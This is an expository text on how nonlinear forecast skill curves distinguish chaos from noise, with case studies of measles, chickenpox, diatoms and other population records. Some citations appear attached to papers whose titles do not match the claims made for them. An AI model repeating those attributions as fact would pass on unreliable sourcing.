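With 300 forecasts, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.06, so no forecast skill is detectable after the sixth step. The curve has no flat shoulder because the nearest neighbours in such a small library are already some distance from the target. The decline is gradual because this distance varies. Targets with a very close neighbour stay predictable for several steps, while the others become unpredictable almost at once, and ρ is calculated over all of them.

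Forecasts from past patterns can also succeed where linear analysis finds no structure. The output of the logistic map at a = 4 passes linear tests for white noise, and the best linear forecast is the average, which has no skill. May reports that the nonlinear method still predicts the next one or two values with ρ = 0.89.

### Why skill stays level for a cycle with measurement error

Now suppose the true series is a regular cycle with variance V, and the observer adds an independent error with variance s² to each value. Nobody can predict these errors, so the best possible forecast is the cycle itself. The forecasts have variance V, the observations have variance V + s², and the covariance between them is V. The correlation is therefore

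ρ = V/√(V(V + s²)) = √(V/(V + s²)).

The number of steps does not appear in this formula. A sine wave between −1 and 1 has V = 1/2, and an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 has s² = 1/12. The best possible skill is then √(0.5/0.583) = 0.926, whether the forecast is one step ahead or a hundred.

A forecast from neighbours falls somewhat short of this, because the values that followed the neighbours also contain errors, and averaging removes only part of them. With the weights in the worked example of simplex projection, 51% of the error variance remains in the forecast, which lowers ρ to 0.889 even if the neighbours match the target's position in the cycle perfectly. Copying a single neighbour would give 0.857. The exact weighting matters little. *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries*, a study of mosquito numbers, divides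 each distance by the mean distance instead of the smallest one, which spreads the weight more evenly and would raise ρ to 0.897 for the same three neighbours. All these figures are the same at every horizon.

Measurement error also makes the method pick neighbours from slightly the wrong point in the cycle. But a neighbour 20 degrees ahead of the target now will still be 20 degrees ahead ten steps later. For a sine wave, this multiplies ρ by cos 20°, or 0.94, at all horizons. The main difference from chaos is that an error in position along a cycle neither grows nor shrinks, so the corresponding Lyapunov exponent is zero.

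Two choices by the analyst can nevertheless make a cycle's curve fall. One is an embedding dimension, E, that is too small. Suppose someone records an annual sine wave monthly, without error, and uses E = 1. Each value occurs twice a year, once on the way up and once on the way down, and the forecast averages the two futures. Skill at T months is then the absolute value of cos(30° × T), which is 0.87 at one month, 0.50 at two and zero at three. Over those three months the curve looks like that of a chaotic series. At six months, however, skill is back to 1, because both futures lead to the same value. With E = 2, the direction of change distinguishes the two cases and the curve is level.

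The other choice is differencing, which replaces the series with its changes from one step to the next. It is commonly used to remove slow drifts, but it makes successive changes share a measurement error. If this month's count is too high, the change from last month is too large and the change to next month will probably be too small. The error helps to predict the next change, but none of the later ones. For the monthly sine wave with errors between −0.5 and 0.5, a forecaster who knew the cycle and used the last three changes could reach a skill of about 0.81 at one month, but only 0.67 at any longer horizon. When a noisy series has been differenced, it is therefore worth checking whether skill keeps falling after the second step.

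A curve can also be level at zero. González, Reyes and Guerrero (2001), in *Exact solutions to chaotic and stochastic systems*, tried the method on series from the formula x(n) = sin²(θπzⁿ). With z = 2, the formula reproduces the logistic map at a = 4, and larger whole numbers give other chaotic series with λ = ln z. With z = π, no number of past values is enough to determine the next one. For that series, they found no correlation between forecasts and observations at one step or further ahead. They concluded that the method separates chaos from randomness efficiently but cannot tell one random series from another. A level curve at zero means only that similar pasts did not lead to similar futures, and an exact formula may still have produced the series, as it did here.

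### Chaos observed with measurement error

The title of the 1990 paper presents chaos and measurement error as alternatives, but a real record can easily contain both. Consider a forecaster who knows the tent map's rule and applies it to the latest reading, which contains a measurement error. The error now enters twice. It is present in the starting value, where chaos magnifies it, and a fresh error is present in the observation that the forecaster has to match. If the errors are independent, the skill is the product of two factors:

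ρ(T) = √(V/(V + s²)) × (skill at predicting the true value T steps ahead).

The square root is the same ceiling as for the cycle, and the other factor falls with T, as in the tent map calculation. For errors uniformly distributed over ±0.05 or ±0.10, the product is as follows.

| Steps ahead | ρ, errors within ±0.05 | ρ, errors within ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.730 |
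| 3 | 0.740 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.231 | about zero or below |

The forecast skill curves start below 1 and still fall as the horizon grows. Doubling the measurement error makes skill collapse almost exactly one step sooner, because one step of the map also doubles an error. The ceiling on skill is 0.995 for the smaller errors and 0.981 for the larger ones, so nearly all the loss comes from the error in the starting value. Even small measurement errors can therefore greatly shorten the useful range of forecasts in a chaotic system.

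In principle, the level of the skill curve when extended back to a horizon of zero depends on the size of the measurement error, while the rate at which the shortfall grows depends on λ. In forecasts from a library, errors in the neighbours make these two effects harder to separate. An error in the value that followed a neighbour lowers skill by about the same amount at all horizons, so it affects the level. An error in a neighbour's delay vector makes the method choose a past state that was not really close to the present one. Chaos then magnifies the difference, so skill falls sooner and one-step skill is also lower.

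A small library has the same effect, even without measurement error. If N points cover an attractor of dimension D, the typical distance between neighbours is roughly N^(−1/D) of the attractor's width. For 100 points, that is 1% of the width in one dimension, 10% in two and 22% in three. A 10% error that doubles at each step, as in the tent map, would reduce one-step skill to about 0.8. The curve would then begin at the level one might expect from a noisy record. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the number of variables limits forecasts from past analogues more than chaos does.

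A chaotic system with too many variables for the library gives the same flat curve near zero as white noise does. When May and colleagues coupled more and more logistic maps together, the forecasts eventually failed and the series looked random, although each map still followed its rule exactly.

Repeating the forecasts with half the library can show whether low one-step skill comes from a sparse library. Halving the library increases the distance between neighbours but doesn't change the size of the measurement errors. If one-step skill hardly drops, more data of the same quality would probably not raise it much, and measurement error or some other source of randomness is the more likely limit.

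Added noise can lower forecast skill. In the tent map data of Park and colleagues, simplex projection had a one-step skill of 0.96 without added noise, while a moderately nonlinear S-map had a skill of 0.75 with normally distributed noise added. The methods differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A reader could not tell from the 0.75 alone whether it came from noisy measurements, too few past patterns or a system with more variables.

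### Estimating the Lyapunov exponent from the fall

If the starting error is small and grows by a factor of exp(λ) per step, the squared error grows by exp(2λ), and so does the shortfall 1 − ρ. A graph of ln(1 − ρ) against the horizon should then begin as a straight line with slope 2λ, from which λ can be estimated. González and colleagues mention this use of the curve, and Tsonis and Elsner also say that nonlinear forecasting can estimate the degree of chaos. The method is attractive for short records because it uses all the forecasts and does not require following individual pairs of neighbours as they separate.

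This estimate of λ works well between the first two horizons in the tent map results of Park and colleagues. The shortfall rises from 0.037 to 0.157, a factor of 4.2, so λ is about half of ln 4.2, or 0.72. The true value is ln 2 = 0.693. But between two and three steps the shortfall only doubles, from 0.157 to 0.320, which would give λ = 0.36. By then many of the forecasts are so far off that their errors can't grow much more. The estimate therefore depends on the earliest part of the curve, where there may be only two or three usable points.

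A small correction is possible because the formula ρ = 1 − MSE/(2σ²) assumes that forecasts vary as much as the data, but averages of several neighbours vary less. For the best possible average, MSE = σ²(1 − ρ²), so 1 − ρ² is a better measure of error than 1 − ρ. This measure grows by a factor of 3.98 between the first two horizons, which gives λ = 0.69. The close agreement is partly luck, since sampling error alone makes an estimate from 300 forecasts uncertain by roughly 0.08. When the errors are small, 1 − ρ and 1 − ρ² give nearly the same growth rate.

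Measurement error causes a larger bias. Suppose it caps skill at 0.90, and the forecaster has combined enough past readings to know the present state of the tent map to within about 0.01. Skill is then 0.898 at one step and 0.892 at two. The shortfall grows only from 0.102 to 0.108, which would give λ = 0.03, as if the series were barely chaotic. Dividing each ρ by the cap before calculating the shortfall would correct this, but the forecaster rarely knows the cap. The forecaster has to estimate the size of the measurement error from other data, such as repeated counts of the same sample.

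Even with perfect data, the decline in ρ can give a misleading estimate of λ, because λ is an average of logarithms, whereas ρ depends on the mean squared error. Suppose a system multiplies errors by 4 half of the time and leaves them unchanged the other half. Errors typically grow by a factor of 2 per step, so λ = ln 2, and squared errors typically grow by a factor of exp(2λ) = 4. But the mean squared error grows by a factor of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, because the few large errors dominate it. The mean square of the map's slope is at least exp(2λ), and the two are equal only if the slope has the same size everywhere, as in the tent map.

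The logistic map at a = 4 is a real system that closely resembles this example. Its slope is 4(1 − 2x), which becomes 4cos(2θ) when x = sin²(θ). The angle is evenly distributed in the long run, so the average of cos²(2θ) is 1/2 and the average squared slope is 16 × 1/2 = 8. The mean squared error therefore grows by a factor of 8 at each step while the errors remain small. Estimating λ as half the logarithm of this factor gives ½ ln 8 = 1.04, which is 50% above the true value of 0.693.

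Whether this happens depends on how the starting errors are distributed. The factor of 8 applies if they are equally large everywhere, as measurement errors may be. Distances to neighbours in a library vary. Values of the logistic map are often near 0 and 1, so neighbours are closest there, where the map is also steepest. In a noise-free library, the small distances offset the steep slopes, and the mean squared error grows by a factor of 4 per step, as expected from λ. The same chaotic system can therefore produce a growth factor of 4 when the errors come from a sparse library and 8 when they come from inaccurate readings.

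*Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* makes the point that early error growth depends on the nature of the initial uncertainty, and that arguments from uniform error growth are misleading. Early error growth can also depend on the scale used to measure the variable. If u follows the tent map, then x = sin²(πu/2) follows the logistic map at a = 4, so the two maps are the same system on different scales and have the same λ. But a starting error of 0.01 everywhere gives a skill of 0.990 after two steps on the tent map's scale and about 0.974 on the logistic map's.

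One remedy is to average the logarithms of the absolute errors at each horizon instead of the squared errors. For small errors, this average rises by λ per step however the slopes vary. It works less well in noisy records, because the error in the observed target hides the small forecast errors that the logarithm is meant to bring out.

Even an exact value of λ is little help in judging a particular forecast. Ziehmann (2000) lists three obstacles to predicting forecast error: the result depends on the measure of error, the growth of an uncertainty depends on its size, and the errors in the model are often unknown until afterwards. Smith and co-authors proved that several common chaotic systems have regions in which all uncertainties shrink for a time, and that a positive λ alone does not place a finite limit on prediction. A forecast made in one of these regions can stay accurate beyond the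 horizon calculated from the average growth rate.

The estimate also cannot confirm that the series is chaotic, because any skill curve that starts high and falls will give a positive number. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random draw, the best possible skill is 0.90 at one step and 0.81 at two. The shortfall from 1 grows by a factor of 1.9, which would give λ = 0.32 even though the process is not chaotic. The analyst has to rule out such random processes before interpreting the rate of the fall as a Lyapunov exponent.

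### Mixed and irregular curves

Many records combine a strong cycle with less regular fluctuations, so forecast skill falls with the horizon but does not reach zero. Suppose an annual cycle accounts for three quarters of the variance and chaos for the rest. At short horizons, a good forecast captures both and ρ is close to 1. At long horizons, only the cycle remains predictable and ρ levels off at √0.75, or 0.87. An analyst could easily mistake a drop from 1 to 0.87 for a level curve, especially in a short record. Poon, Li and Wu (2010), in *A unified theory of chaos linking nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics*, give this as one of two situations in which forecasting tests can miss chaos. The other is measurement error that is correlated from one observation to the next. They find that the approach works better when the measurement errors are uncorrelated.

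Subtracting the average annual cycle before forecasting makes the decline easier to see. In this example, ρ for the remaining series would fall from near 1 to zero. But the cycle has to be estimated from the library alone, or information about the test data will leak into the forecasts. Subtracting it also assumes that the cycle and the irregular part add together, which is doubtful where the season changes how the system responds, as school terms do in measles.

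Some curves fall and then rise again, or have isolated peaks. *The causal nexus between energy consumption, carbon emissions and economic growth*, which uses the decline in skill as a check for nonlinearity, treats a U-shaped curve or a few spikes after the decline as inconclusive. Peaks at whole multiples of a year point to a seasonal cycle. If E is too small, the first peak for an annual sine wave comes after only half a year, so a sensible first check is to repeat the forecasts with a larger E.

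The interval between measurements also affects whether a fall in skill is visible. A tent map with a starting error of 0.01 is still quite predictable after four steps but not after six. If someone recorded only every sixth value, skill would be near zero from the first horizon onwards, and the series would look like white noise. The absence of a fall is therefore evidence against chaos only if the measurements are frequent enough to show one.

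| Shape of the curve | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Starts near 1 and falls to about zero | Low-dimensional chaos with accurate measurements; strongly autocorrelated noise; a regular cycle with E too small, if the curve stops before skill recovers |
| Starts well below 1 and keeps falling | Chaos with measurement error; chaos with a sparse library or many variables; autocorrelated noise; white noise, if the analyst chose E and τ for the best one-step skill on the same data |
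| Level and close to 1 | A regular cycle with accurate measurements; chaos so slow that the longest horizon is too short to show the fall |
| Level, clearly between 0 and 1 | A regular cycle with measurement error; a strong cycle plus a small chaotic part whose fall is too slight to detect |
| Level at about zero | White noise; chaos with too many variables for the library; chaos measured too rarely |
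| Drops after the first step, then level above zero | A noisy cycle after differencing; a cycle plus chaos or noise that loses its predictability quickly |
| Falls gradually, then level above zero | A cycle plus chaos; a cycle plus autocorrelated noise |
| U-shaped, or with separate peaks | A cycle with E too small; a seasonal cycle mixed with chaos or noise; chance variation in a short record |

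## What the test showed in measles, chickenpox and plankton records

Sugihara and May applied the test to records of measles and chickenpox cases in New York City and to counts of diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, off the coast of California. They concluded that measles and the diatoms were probably chaotic, and that chickenpox followed a yearly cycle with noise. Most of the later argument has been about measles.

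Few biological records are as good as those of childhood diseases. Ellner, Bailey and colleagues (1996) note in *Noise and Nonlinearity in Epidemics* that epidemic series typically have over 400 values, while series for larger organisms usually have 30 to 100. The epidemic counts are probably more accurate too, because health authorities consider it important to report cases. A convincing case for chaos in measles would therefore make weaker evidence from other populations easier to believe.

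### New York epidemics and Californian diatoms

The New York figures come from an article that Wayne London and James Yorke published in 1973. According to University of Western Ontario notes on the data, the measles series runs from 1928 to 1972 and the chickenpox series from 1931 to 1972. Sugihara and May used the measles series only up to 1963, when vaccination began to change the epidemics. In all three records they replaced the counts with the changes from one count to the next, which weakens the correlation between successive values. They then used the first half of each record to forecast the second.

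| | Measles | Chickenpox | Diatoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | New York City | New York City | Scripps Pier, California |
| Length | 432 months | about 500 months | about 830 weeks |
| Best E, with τ = 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Skill as Tp increases | falls | stays level | falls, from a low start |
| Verdict | low-dimensional chaos | yearly cycle plus noise | chaos mixed with noise |

Differencing a noisy cycle can lower forecast skill between the first and second steps, but skill for measles kept falling after the second step. In 1992, Martin Casdagli compared forecasts of New York measles from models ranging from linear to strongly nonlinear. Ellner and colleagues report that the nonlinear models reduced the root-mean-square error by 25% compared with the linear model. Casdagli took this as evidence of nonlinear dynamics, though not necessarily of chaos.

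A regular cycle with measurement error should produce a level curve, like the one for chickenpox. Linear forecasts should do well on such a series, because a pure sine wave follows a linear rule. For a yearly sine wave recorded monthly, each value equals 1.73 times the previous value, minus the value before that. Nonlinear forecasts can improve on linear ones only where the yearly cycle departs from a sine wave.

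A different method led to the same conclusions about measles and chickenpox. Okabe and Yamane (1998), in *The Theory of KM2O-Langevin Equations and Its Applications to Data Analysis (III)*, built regressions from products of past values, such as x(t)² or x(t)·x(t−1), and measured how much of the present value the past could account for. Both records seemed to follow a deterministic rule, but only measles seemed chaotic. Their judgement about chaos also relied on prediction, so it does not rule out a random process that becomes harder to predict further ahead.

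The diatom result is harder to interpret. A curve that starts low and falls is as consistent with autocorrelated noise or a sparse library as with chaos plus measurement error. The counts also combined many species, which may have had different dynamics. In North Pacific records, the physical variables behave like linear random processes, while biological series with similar properties show low-dimensional nonlinearity. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that plankton numbers are irregular because they follow an irregular ocean. But a population can respond nonlinearly to random conditions without being chaotic.

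### Why Birmingham and the whole country gave different answers

Sugihara, Grenfell and May (1990) next applied the test to measles in Britain. The disease again looked like low-dimensional chaos in the data for individual cities, but like a two-year cycle with noise in the data for the whole country.

May reports that for England and Wales together, from 1948 to 1966, forecast skill stayed roughly level as the horizon increased, and the nonlinear forecasts did no better than piecewise linear ones. For Birmingham alone, the best settings were almost the same (E = 7 instead of 8, with τ = 2 in both cases), but skill fell as the horizon increased. Other large cities in Britain and the United States gave results like Birmingham's, while London's were between Birmingham's and the national ones. In the cities, short-term nonlinear forecasts were also much better than the best linear ones.

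These libraries are small, since half of the national record covers only nine and a half years and gives about 100 delay vectors when each reaches back 14 months. With E = 8, each forecast averages nine of them. Nine and a half years contain fewer than five two-year cycles, so at most five of the nine neighbours can come from the same month of the cycle as the target. The rest must come from other calendar months or from the other year of the cycle.

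May's explanation for the difference between city and country is that adding up the cities averages out their individual irregularities. Suppose every city has the same regular cycle, with variance V, plus an irregular part of its own, with variance W, and that the irregular parts are unrelated. When M cities are added together, the cycles reinforce one another and their combined variance is M²V. The irregular parts partly cancel, so their combined variance is only MW. The cycle's share of the total variance is therefore

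MV/(MV + W).

At long horizons only the cycle is predictable, and the highest possible ρ is the square root of this share. The figures below assume that V and W are equal.

| Number of cities | Cycle's share of variance | Long-range ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Skill could fall visibly, from nearly 1 to 0.71, in a single city with accurate counts, but only to 0.95 in the total for ten cities. Even that small fall would probably not appear, and the curve would be level from the start, because short-range forecasts of the total could not make use of the chaos. The national count does not show which cities have many susceptible children and which have just had an epidemic. To recover that information, a delay vector would have to represent the state of every city at once, and no record of this length could supply enough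 similar vectors.

The cancellation depends on how the cities are synchronized. School terms can keep the yearly cycle in step across the country. If the irregular parts were also in step, the national series would look like Birmingham's on a larger scale. If half the cities had their major epidemics in odd years and half in even years, the two-year cycle would disappear from the total too. The national record has a two-year cycle, so most of the cities must have been roughly in step on that cycle. London's intermediate result may have a similar explanation, since the city has over three million people and epidemics in its districts need not coincide.

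But this calculation only requires the irregular parts to be unrelated from one city to another, not chaotic. Each city could have its own random shocks, such as a local outbreak of another illness that keeps children at home. This dynamic noise would make forecasting skill fall with the horizon in a single city, but it would largely cancel when the cities are added, leaving the national curve level. The contrast between Birmingham and the country is good evidence that the scale of the data matters, but it is consistent with dynamic noise as well as chaos.

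### Random outbreaks and the reanalysis of epidemic records

In 1992 Lewi Stone tested this alternative for New York by simulating measles outbreaks with random rules that contained no low-dimensional chaos. The forecasting test could not distinguish the simulated outbreaks from the real record.

A much simpler example than Stone's shows how this can happen. Suppose an outbreak occurs every spring and lasts three months, with the same number of cases in each month and none during the rest of the year. Each outbreak's size is random and independent of earlier ones, and the standard deviation of the sizes equals their average. The best possible forecaster knows the calendar but learns an outbreak's size only in its first month. One month ahead, the forecaster can predict the second and third months exactly but has to use the average size for the first. Two months ahead, the forecaster can predict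 only the third month exactly, and at longer horizons none of the three. The forecaster's skill is 0.90 at one month, 0.79 at two and 0.65 from three months onwards.

The decline in forecast accuracy occurs because an outbreak follows a familiar course once it has begun, but the next one is independent of it. Exponential growth of small errors does not cause the decline. Real epidemics also rise and fall over several months, so a similar decline for measles may only mean that the forecasts extend past the current outbreak.

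Ellner and colleagues tested whether the records contained any evidence of nonlinearity. They compared each of 12 measles series and 10 series for mumps, rubella and chickenpox with surrogates, which are random series with the same linear correlations. They did not treat a repeating two- or three-year cycle as enough evidence of nonlinearity, because a linear system driven by random shocks can produce one. For most comparisons, they first removed the average seasonal pattern so that the yearly cycle would not count as evidence either.

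They used eight statistics. Some measured whether the series looked different when run backwards, and others measured how closely its delay vectors clustered. May suggested another kind, based on "predicting" the past from the future. In the logistic map, each value determines the next one exactly but could have come from either of two earlier values, so prediction works better forwards than backwards.

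Ten of the 12 measles series differed significantly from their surrogates on at least one of eight statistics, compared with three of the 10 series for the other diseases. If the statistics were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a purely linear series would differ on at least one of them 34% of the time. Chance would then produce about three positive results in 10 series, but it would produce 10 in 12 less than once in a thousand sets of 12 series. These figures are rough because the statistics are related, and epidemics in different cities may be too, but the contrast between measles and the other diseases is hard to dismiss as chance. No single statistic was significant for all the measles series, so the analysis did not identify one kind of nonlinearity common to them.

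Ellner and colleagues then looked for chaos by fitting a nonlinear formula to each series and calculating the Lyapunov exponent λ from its slopes. The formula included a random term, so that dynamic noise would not automatically count as divergence. It also included the time of year. Without that, the method can treat a spring month and an autumn month with similar histories as nearby states. They then move apart because the seasons differ, which can look like chaos. Ellner and colleagues withdrew an earlier finding by Ellner of weak chaos in measles for this reason.

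With the clock included, most estimates of λ were at or slightly below zero. The researchers classified the epidemics as only weakly stable and noted that their method was slightly biased towards formulas that were too simple. They gave no standard errors because they thought nobody yet knew how to interpret them for these estimates. The commentary *Repellors attract attention* also calls the historical records inconclusive, since they contain only several hundred points and can have very large sampling errors.

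### The case for chaos from epidemic models

The case for chaos in measles did not rest only on statistical tests. Researchers also had a model of how the disease spreads, the SEIR model, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. New infections occur at a rate

b(t) × susceptible × infectious,

where b(t) measures how much contact people have. It is higher during school terms than in the holidays. Each epidemic uses up susceptible children, and births gradually replace them. May compares the system to a forced pendulum. The supply of susceptible children gives measles a natural rhythm of about two years, while the school calendar pushes it once a year. A system of this kind can be chaotic even though nothing random happens to it.

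*Chaos versus noisy periodicity* (1990) set out three explanations for irregular epidemics: random shocks to a system that would otherwise settle at a steady level, random shocks to a two-year cycle, and irregularity generated by the epidemic itself. It compared the models with real records and concluded that measles was inherently chaotic, while chickenpox approximated a yearly cycle to a degree that depended on population size.

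Two further arguments supported this conclusion. Some features of the measles records appeared in SEIR simulations only when contact rates varied enough with the seasons to make the model chaotic. Tidd, Olsen and Schaffer also found in 1993 that a deterministic SEIR model forecast measles in several large cities better than linear statistical models with random shocks. They argued that purely statistical methods ignore what biologists know about transmission, which makes the estimates less precise and chaos easier to miss.

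Both that criticism and the reply to it have some merit. A deterministic SEIR model leaves out random changes in the environment, so it can produce epidemics that are not almost exactly periodic only through chaos. Fitting it to an irregular record therefore favours chaos from the start. The forecasting comparison had a similar weakness. It set a nonlinear, deterministic model based on biology against linear, random, purely statistical ones, and any of these differences could explain the better forecasts.

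In a 1996 paper, Ellner and colleagues added the missing comparison with nonlinear models that include random shocks, using monthly cases from five large cities. They fitted these models to the first half of each record and forecast the second half. For the SEIR model, they made forecasts by finding similar patterns in 200 years of simulated epidemics, which avoided the shortage of real data. All the nonlinear models with random shocks were still more accurate than the deterministic chaotic ones.

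The most accurate model by far combined the two approaches. It tracked the number of susceptible children by adding births and subtracting reported cases, but learned from the data how susceptible and infected children together produced new cases. Its accuracy supports the argument by proponents of chaos that biological knowledge improves forecasts. But the fitted model did not support chaos itself. It had a substantial random component and lay near the border between stability and chaos, with small differences growing in some states of the system and shrinking in others.

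*Measles as a case study in nonlinear forecasting and chaos* also combined epidemic models with nonlinear forecasting. Before vaccination, measles in England and Wales was relatively predictable and mostly followed a two-year cycle, while New York had a mixture of one-, two- and three-year epidemics. Because the places differed in epidemic rhythm as well as in the scale of their data, a difference between their skill curves need not come from combining data from several cities.

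Bryan Grenfell, who co-wrote the 1990 study of British cities, later found little sign of chaos in their measles epidemics. Grenfell, Bjørnstad and Finkenstädt (2002), in *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics*, modelled the disease in 60 towns and cities in England and Wales in two-week steps. Their model calculates new cases from the numbers of infected and susceptible people, with a transmission rate that changes over the school year, then adds births to the susceptible group and subtracts the new cases.

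Grenfell and colleagues started the model from London's estimated state in early 1944 and ran it to the mid-1960s, supplying the actual birth rates but not correcting it from later case counts. It reproduced the long-term pattern of epidemics in the large cities remarkably well. That would be very surprising if measles were strongly chaotic, given the errors in the starting state. They also examined how small differences grew or shrank, and found that the two-year cycle in large cities was highly stable.

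The model can become chaotic, but only if the transmission rate varies more with the seasons than it did in London. There, its standard deviation over the year was about 20% of its average. The model produces a simple two-year cycle when this figure is between 10% and 30%, and chaos when it exceeds 35%.

Grenfell and colleagues attribute the irregularities in large cities mainly to changing birth rates. Births rose by about 30% after the Second World War, and the extra susceptible children allowed a major epidemic every year instead of every second year. In places with fewer than about 300,000 to 500,000 people, chance mattered more, and measles sometimes died out until someone brought it back from elsewhere.

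This explanation conflicts with May's conclusion that changing conditions were not a problem in the measles data, which he inferred by comparing different libraries. But the national record began in 1948 and included only the end of the period of yearly epidemics, so the comparison may have had little chance to detect the change. Epidemiologists have since extended the New York record to 93 years and explained its changes of rhythm with a mechanistic model too.

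Ellner and Turchin (1995), in *Chaos in a Noisy World*, argue that strictly separating chaos from randomness is misleading. They prefer to ask whether a population amplifies or muffles noise. In the reanalyses, measles in large cities falls close to the dividing line, mostly on the muffling side.

### Chaos in other natural populations

Outside epidemics, surveys of natural populations long found almost no chaos. One survey of 634 series identified a single chaotic case. In 2022 a team of ecologists argued that the methods partly explained these results. Most earlier surveys had fitted models in which the next population size depends only on the present one, so the effects of other species looked like noise.

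The team first tried six methods on simulated series with the length and noise of real ecological records. One direct method, which measures how quickly neighbouring delay vectors separate, wrongly reported chaos in 66% of the non-chaotic series because of noise. The most reliable method fitted a linear formula around each point and calculated λ from the fitted slopes. It wrongly reported chaos in 4% of the non-chaotic series and missed 29% of the chaotic ones.

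They then applied this method to 172 field records of 30 to 197 observations each and classified 34% as chaotic. When they allowed only one value in each delay vector, the share dropped to 9.9%. The results varied widely between groups of organisms.

| Group | Share of series classified as chaotic |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 81% |
| Zooplankton | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
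| Mammals | 16% |

If the error rates from the simulations also hold for real populations, correcting for false alarms and missed cases raises the overall share from 34% to (0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or about 45%. But the simulations may not represent nature well, and the series are not all independent. At 12 of the 57 locations, most of the series were classed as chaotic.

The high figure for phytoplankton, the group that includes diatoms, is consistent with Sugihara and May's conclusion about the Californian record. But it offers only limited support, because 33 of the 34 plankton series came from one place, where currents as well as population growth could affect the counts. The team therefore examined another 34 zooplankton series from three lakes, which are more enclosed, and classified 47% as chaotic. They excluded human diseases from the survey, so it does not settle the argument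 about measles.

Random forcing and chaos may also occur together in plankton. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* reports chaos in a simulated community under temperatures that varied with the seasons or at random. *A minimal generalized Lotka-Volterra model links microbiome association diversity to proximity* (2026) acknowledges that chaos may be more common in nature than ecologists once assumed, but proposes that microbial communities have a steady state close to the point where chaos begins. The paper adopts this working hypothesis partly because it fits the stable long-term averages of microbial populations.

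Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, questions whether census data can reveal even nonlinearity, let alone chaos. The analysis uses a model population that is known to be nonlinear and whose only noise is the chance variation that comes from having a finite number of individuals. Lindström treats a few hundred points as an exceptionally long ecological series, and the New York measles record is about that long.

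Experiments, unlike a city's epidemic history, can run the same system repeatedly from different starting points. Mühlbauer, Harpole and Clark (2022), in *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments*, reanalysed laboratory populations that the biologist Georgii Gause studied in the 1930s. One set contained 19 runs of a single-celled predator feeding on yeast, which differed only in the starting numbers of predator and yeast. They used the record of one run to forecast another, and the forecasts became less accurate as the difference in starting numbers increased.

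They then divided the forecast error into parts due to nonlinearity, chaos and randomness, and calculated the chaotic part from how quickly errors grew as they forecast further ahead. Some of what they count as chaos may therefore be dynamic noise. They had also filled gaps in the counts by interpolation, which can make a population look more predictable than it is.

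## Ruling out random processes that imitate chaos

Some random processes also produce a falling skill curve, so the curve is evidence of chaos only after an analyst has ruled them out. Several controls can help, but most test for nonlinearity, which is easier to establish than chaos.

### Random processes whose skill falls

The simplest such process is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a random shock. For the multiple of 0.9 used earlier, the best possible forecast skill T steps ahead is 0.9^T, which is 0.90 at one step, 0.59 at five and 0.35 at ten. Two copies that start apart and receive the same shocks come 10% closer at every step, so λ = ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the process is not chaotic.

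Forecasts from neighbours lose skill faster than this, because the values that followed the neighbours contain shocks of their own. Even if the neighbours matched the present value exactly, the weights from the simplex projection example would give a skill of 0.85 at one step, 0.42 at five and 0.16 at ten.

Dynamic noise has the same effect in nonlinear systems. At a = 2.8, the logistic map settles at a constant population of 0.643. If small random shocks keep pushing the population away from this level, each deviation changes sign and shrinks by a fifth at the next step, because the slope of the map there is 2 − 2.8 = −0.8. A forecaster who knows the map exactly has a skill of 0.8^T when predicting T steps ahead. Skill therefore falls with T in this nonlinear system, even though all the irregularity comes from the shocks.

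Forecast skill for a regular cycle stays level as T increases if the only noise is measurement error, but it falls if random shocks speed up or delay the cycle itself. Suppose the position of a yearly sine wave shifts each month by a random angle with standard deviation s, in radians. The shifts accumulate, so the best possible skill T months ahead falls to exp(−s²T/2). The last row of the table uses a standard deviation of 30 degrees, which is the angle the cycle normally covers in a month.

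| Process | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (0.9), best forecast | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Autoregression (0.9), forecast from neighbours | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Logistic map at a = 2.8 with small shocks | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Yearly cycle with random shifts | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

None of these processes is chaotic, yet an analyst could read any of the four curves as chaos with some measurement error.

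A chaotic system can also receive random shocks. Bradley and Kantz say that an analyst can still identify the deterministic part if the shocks are weak, but that the transition between chaos and noise is often smooth, which leaves no clear answer about which one is present. They think most applications depend less on separating the two than on judging how complex the process is, including whether it is linear.

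### The differencing trap

Differencing, or replacing a series with its step-to-step changes, can make pure noise look predictable. Suppose the values are independent random numbers e(t), which nobody can forecast. The next change is e(t+1) − e(t). If the latest value e(t) is high, the next change will probably be negative.

A forecaster who sees only the last E changes can work out the last E+1 values relative to one another. The best estimate of how unusual the latest value is comes from subtracting the average of these E+1 values from it. If each value has variance s², this difference has variance s²·E/(E+1), while the change to be forecast has variance 2s². The correlation between the best forecast and the actual change is therefore

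ρ = √(E/(2(E+1))).

This is 0.50 for E = 1, 0.61 for E = 3 and 0.65 for E = 6. Two steps ahead, the change is e(t+2) − e(t+1), which shares no term with past changes, so skill is zero from then on. Simplex projection does somewhat worse at one step and would reach 0.51 with E = 3 and four equally weighted, perfectly matching neighbours. The curve still starts well above zero and then drops to zero, and this doesn't depend on a particular choice of settings or a lucky sample.

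Differencing also makes measurement error more prominent. For a yearly sine wave recorded monthly, the variance of the signal falls to 27% of its original value while the variance of independent measurement errors doubles, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 7.5.

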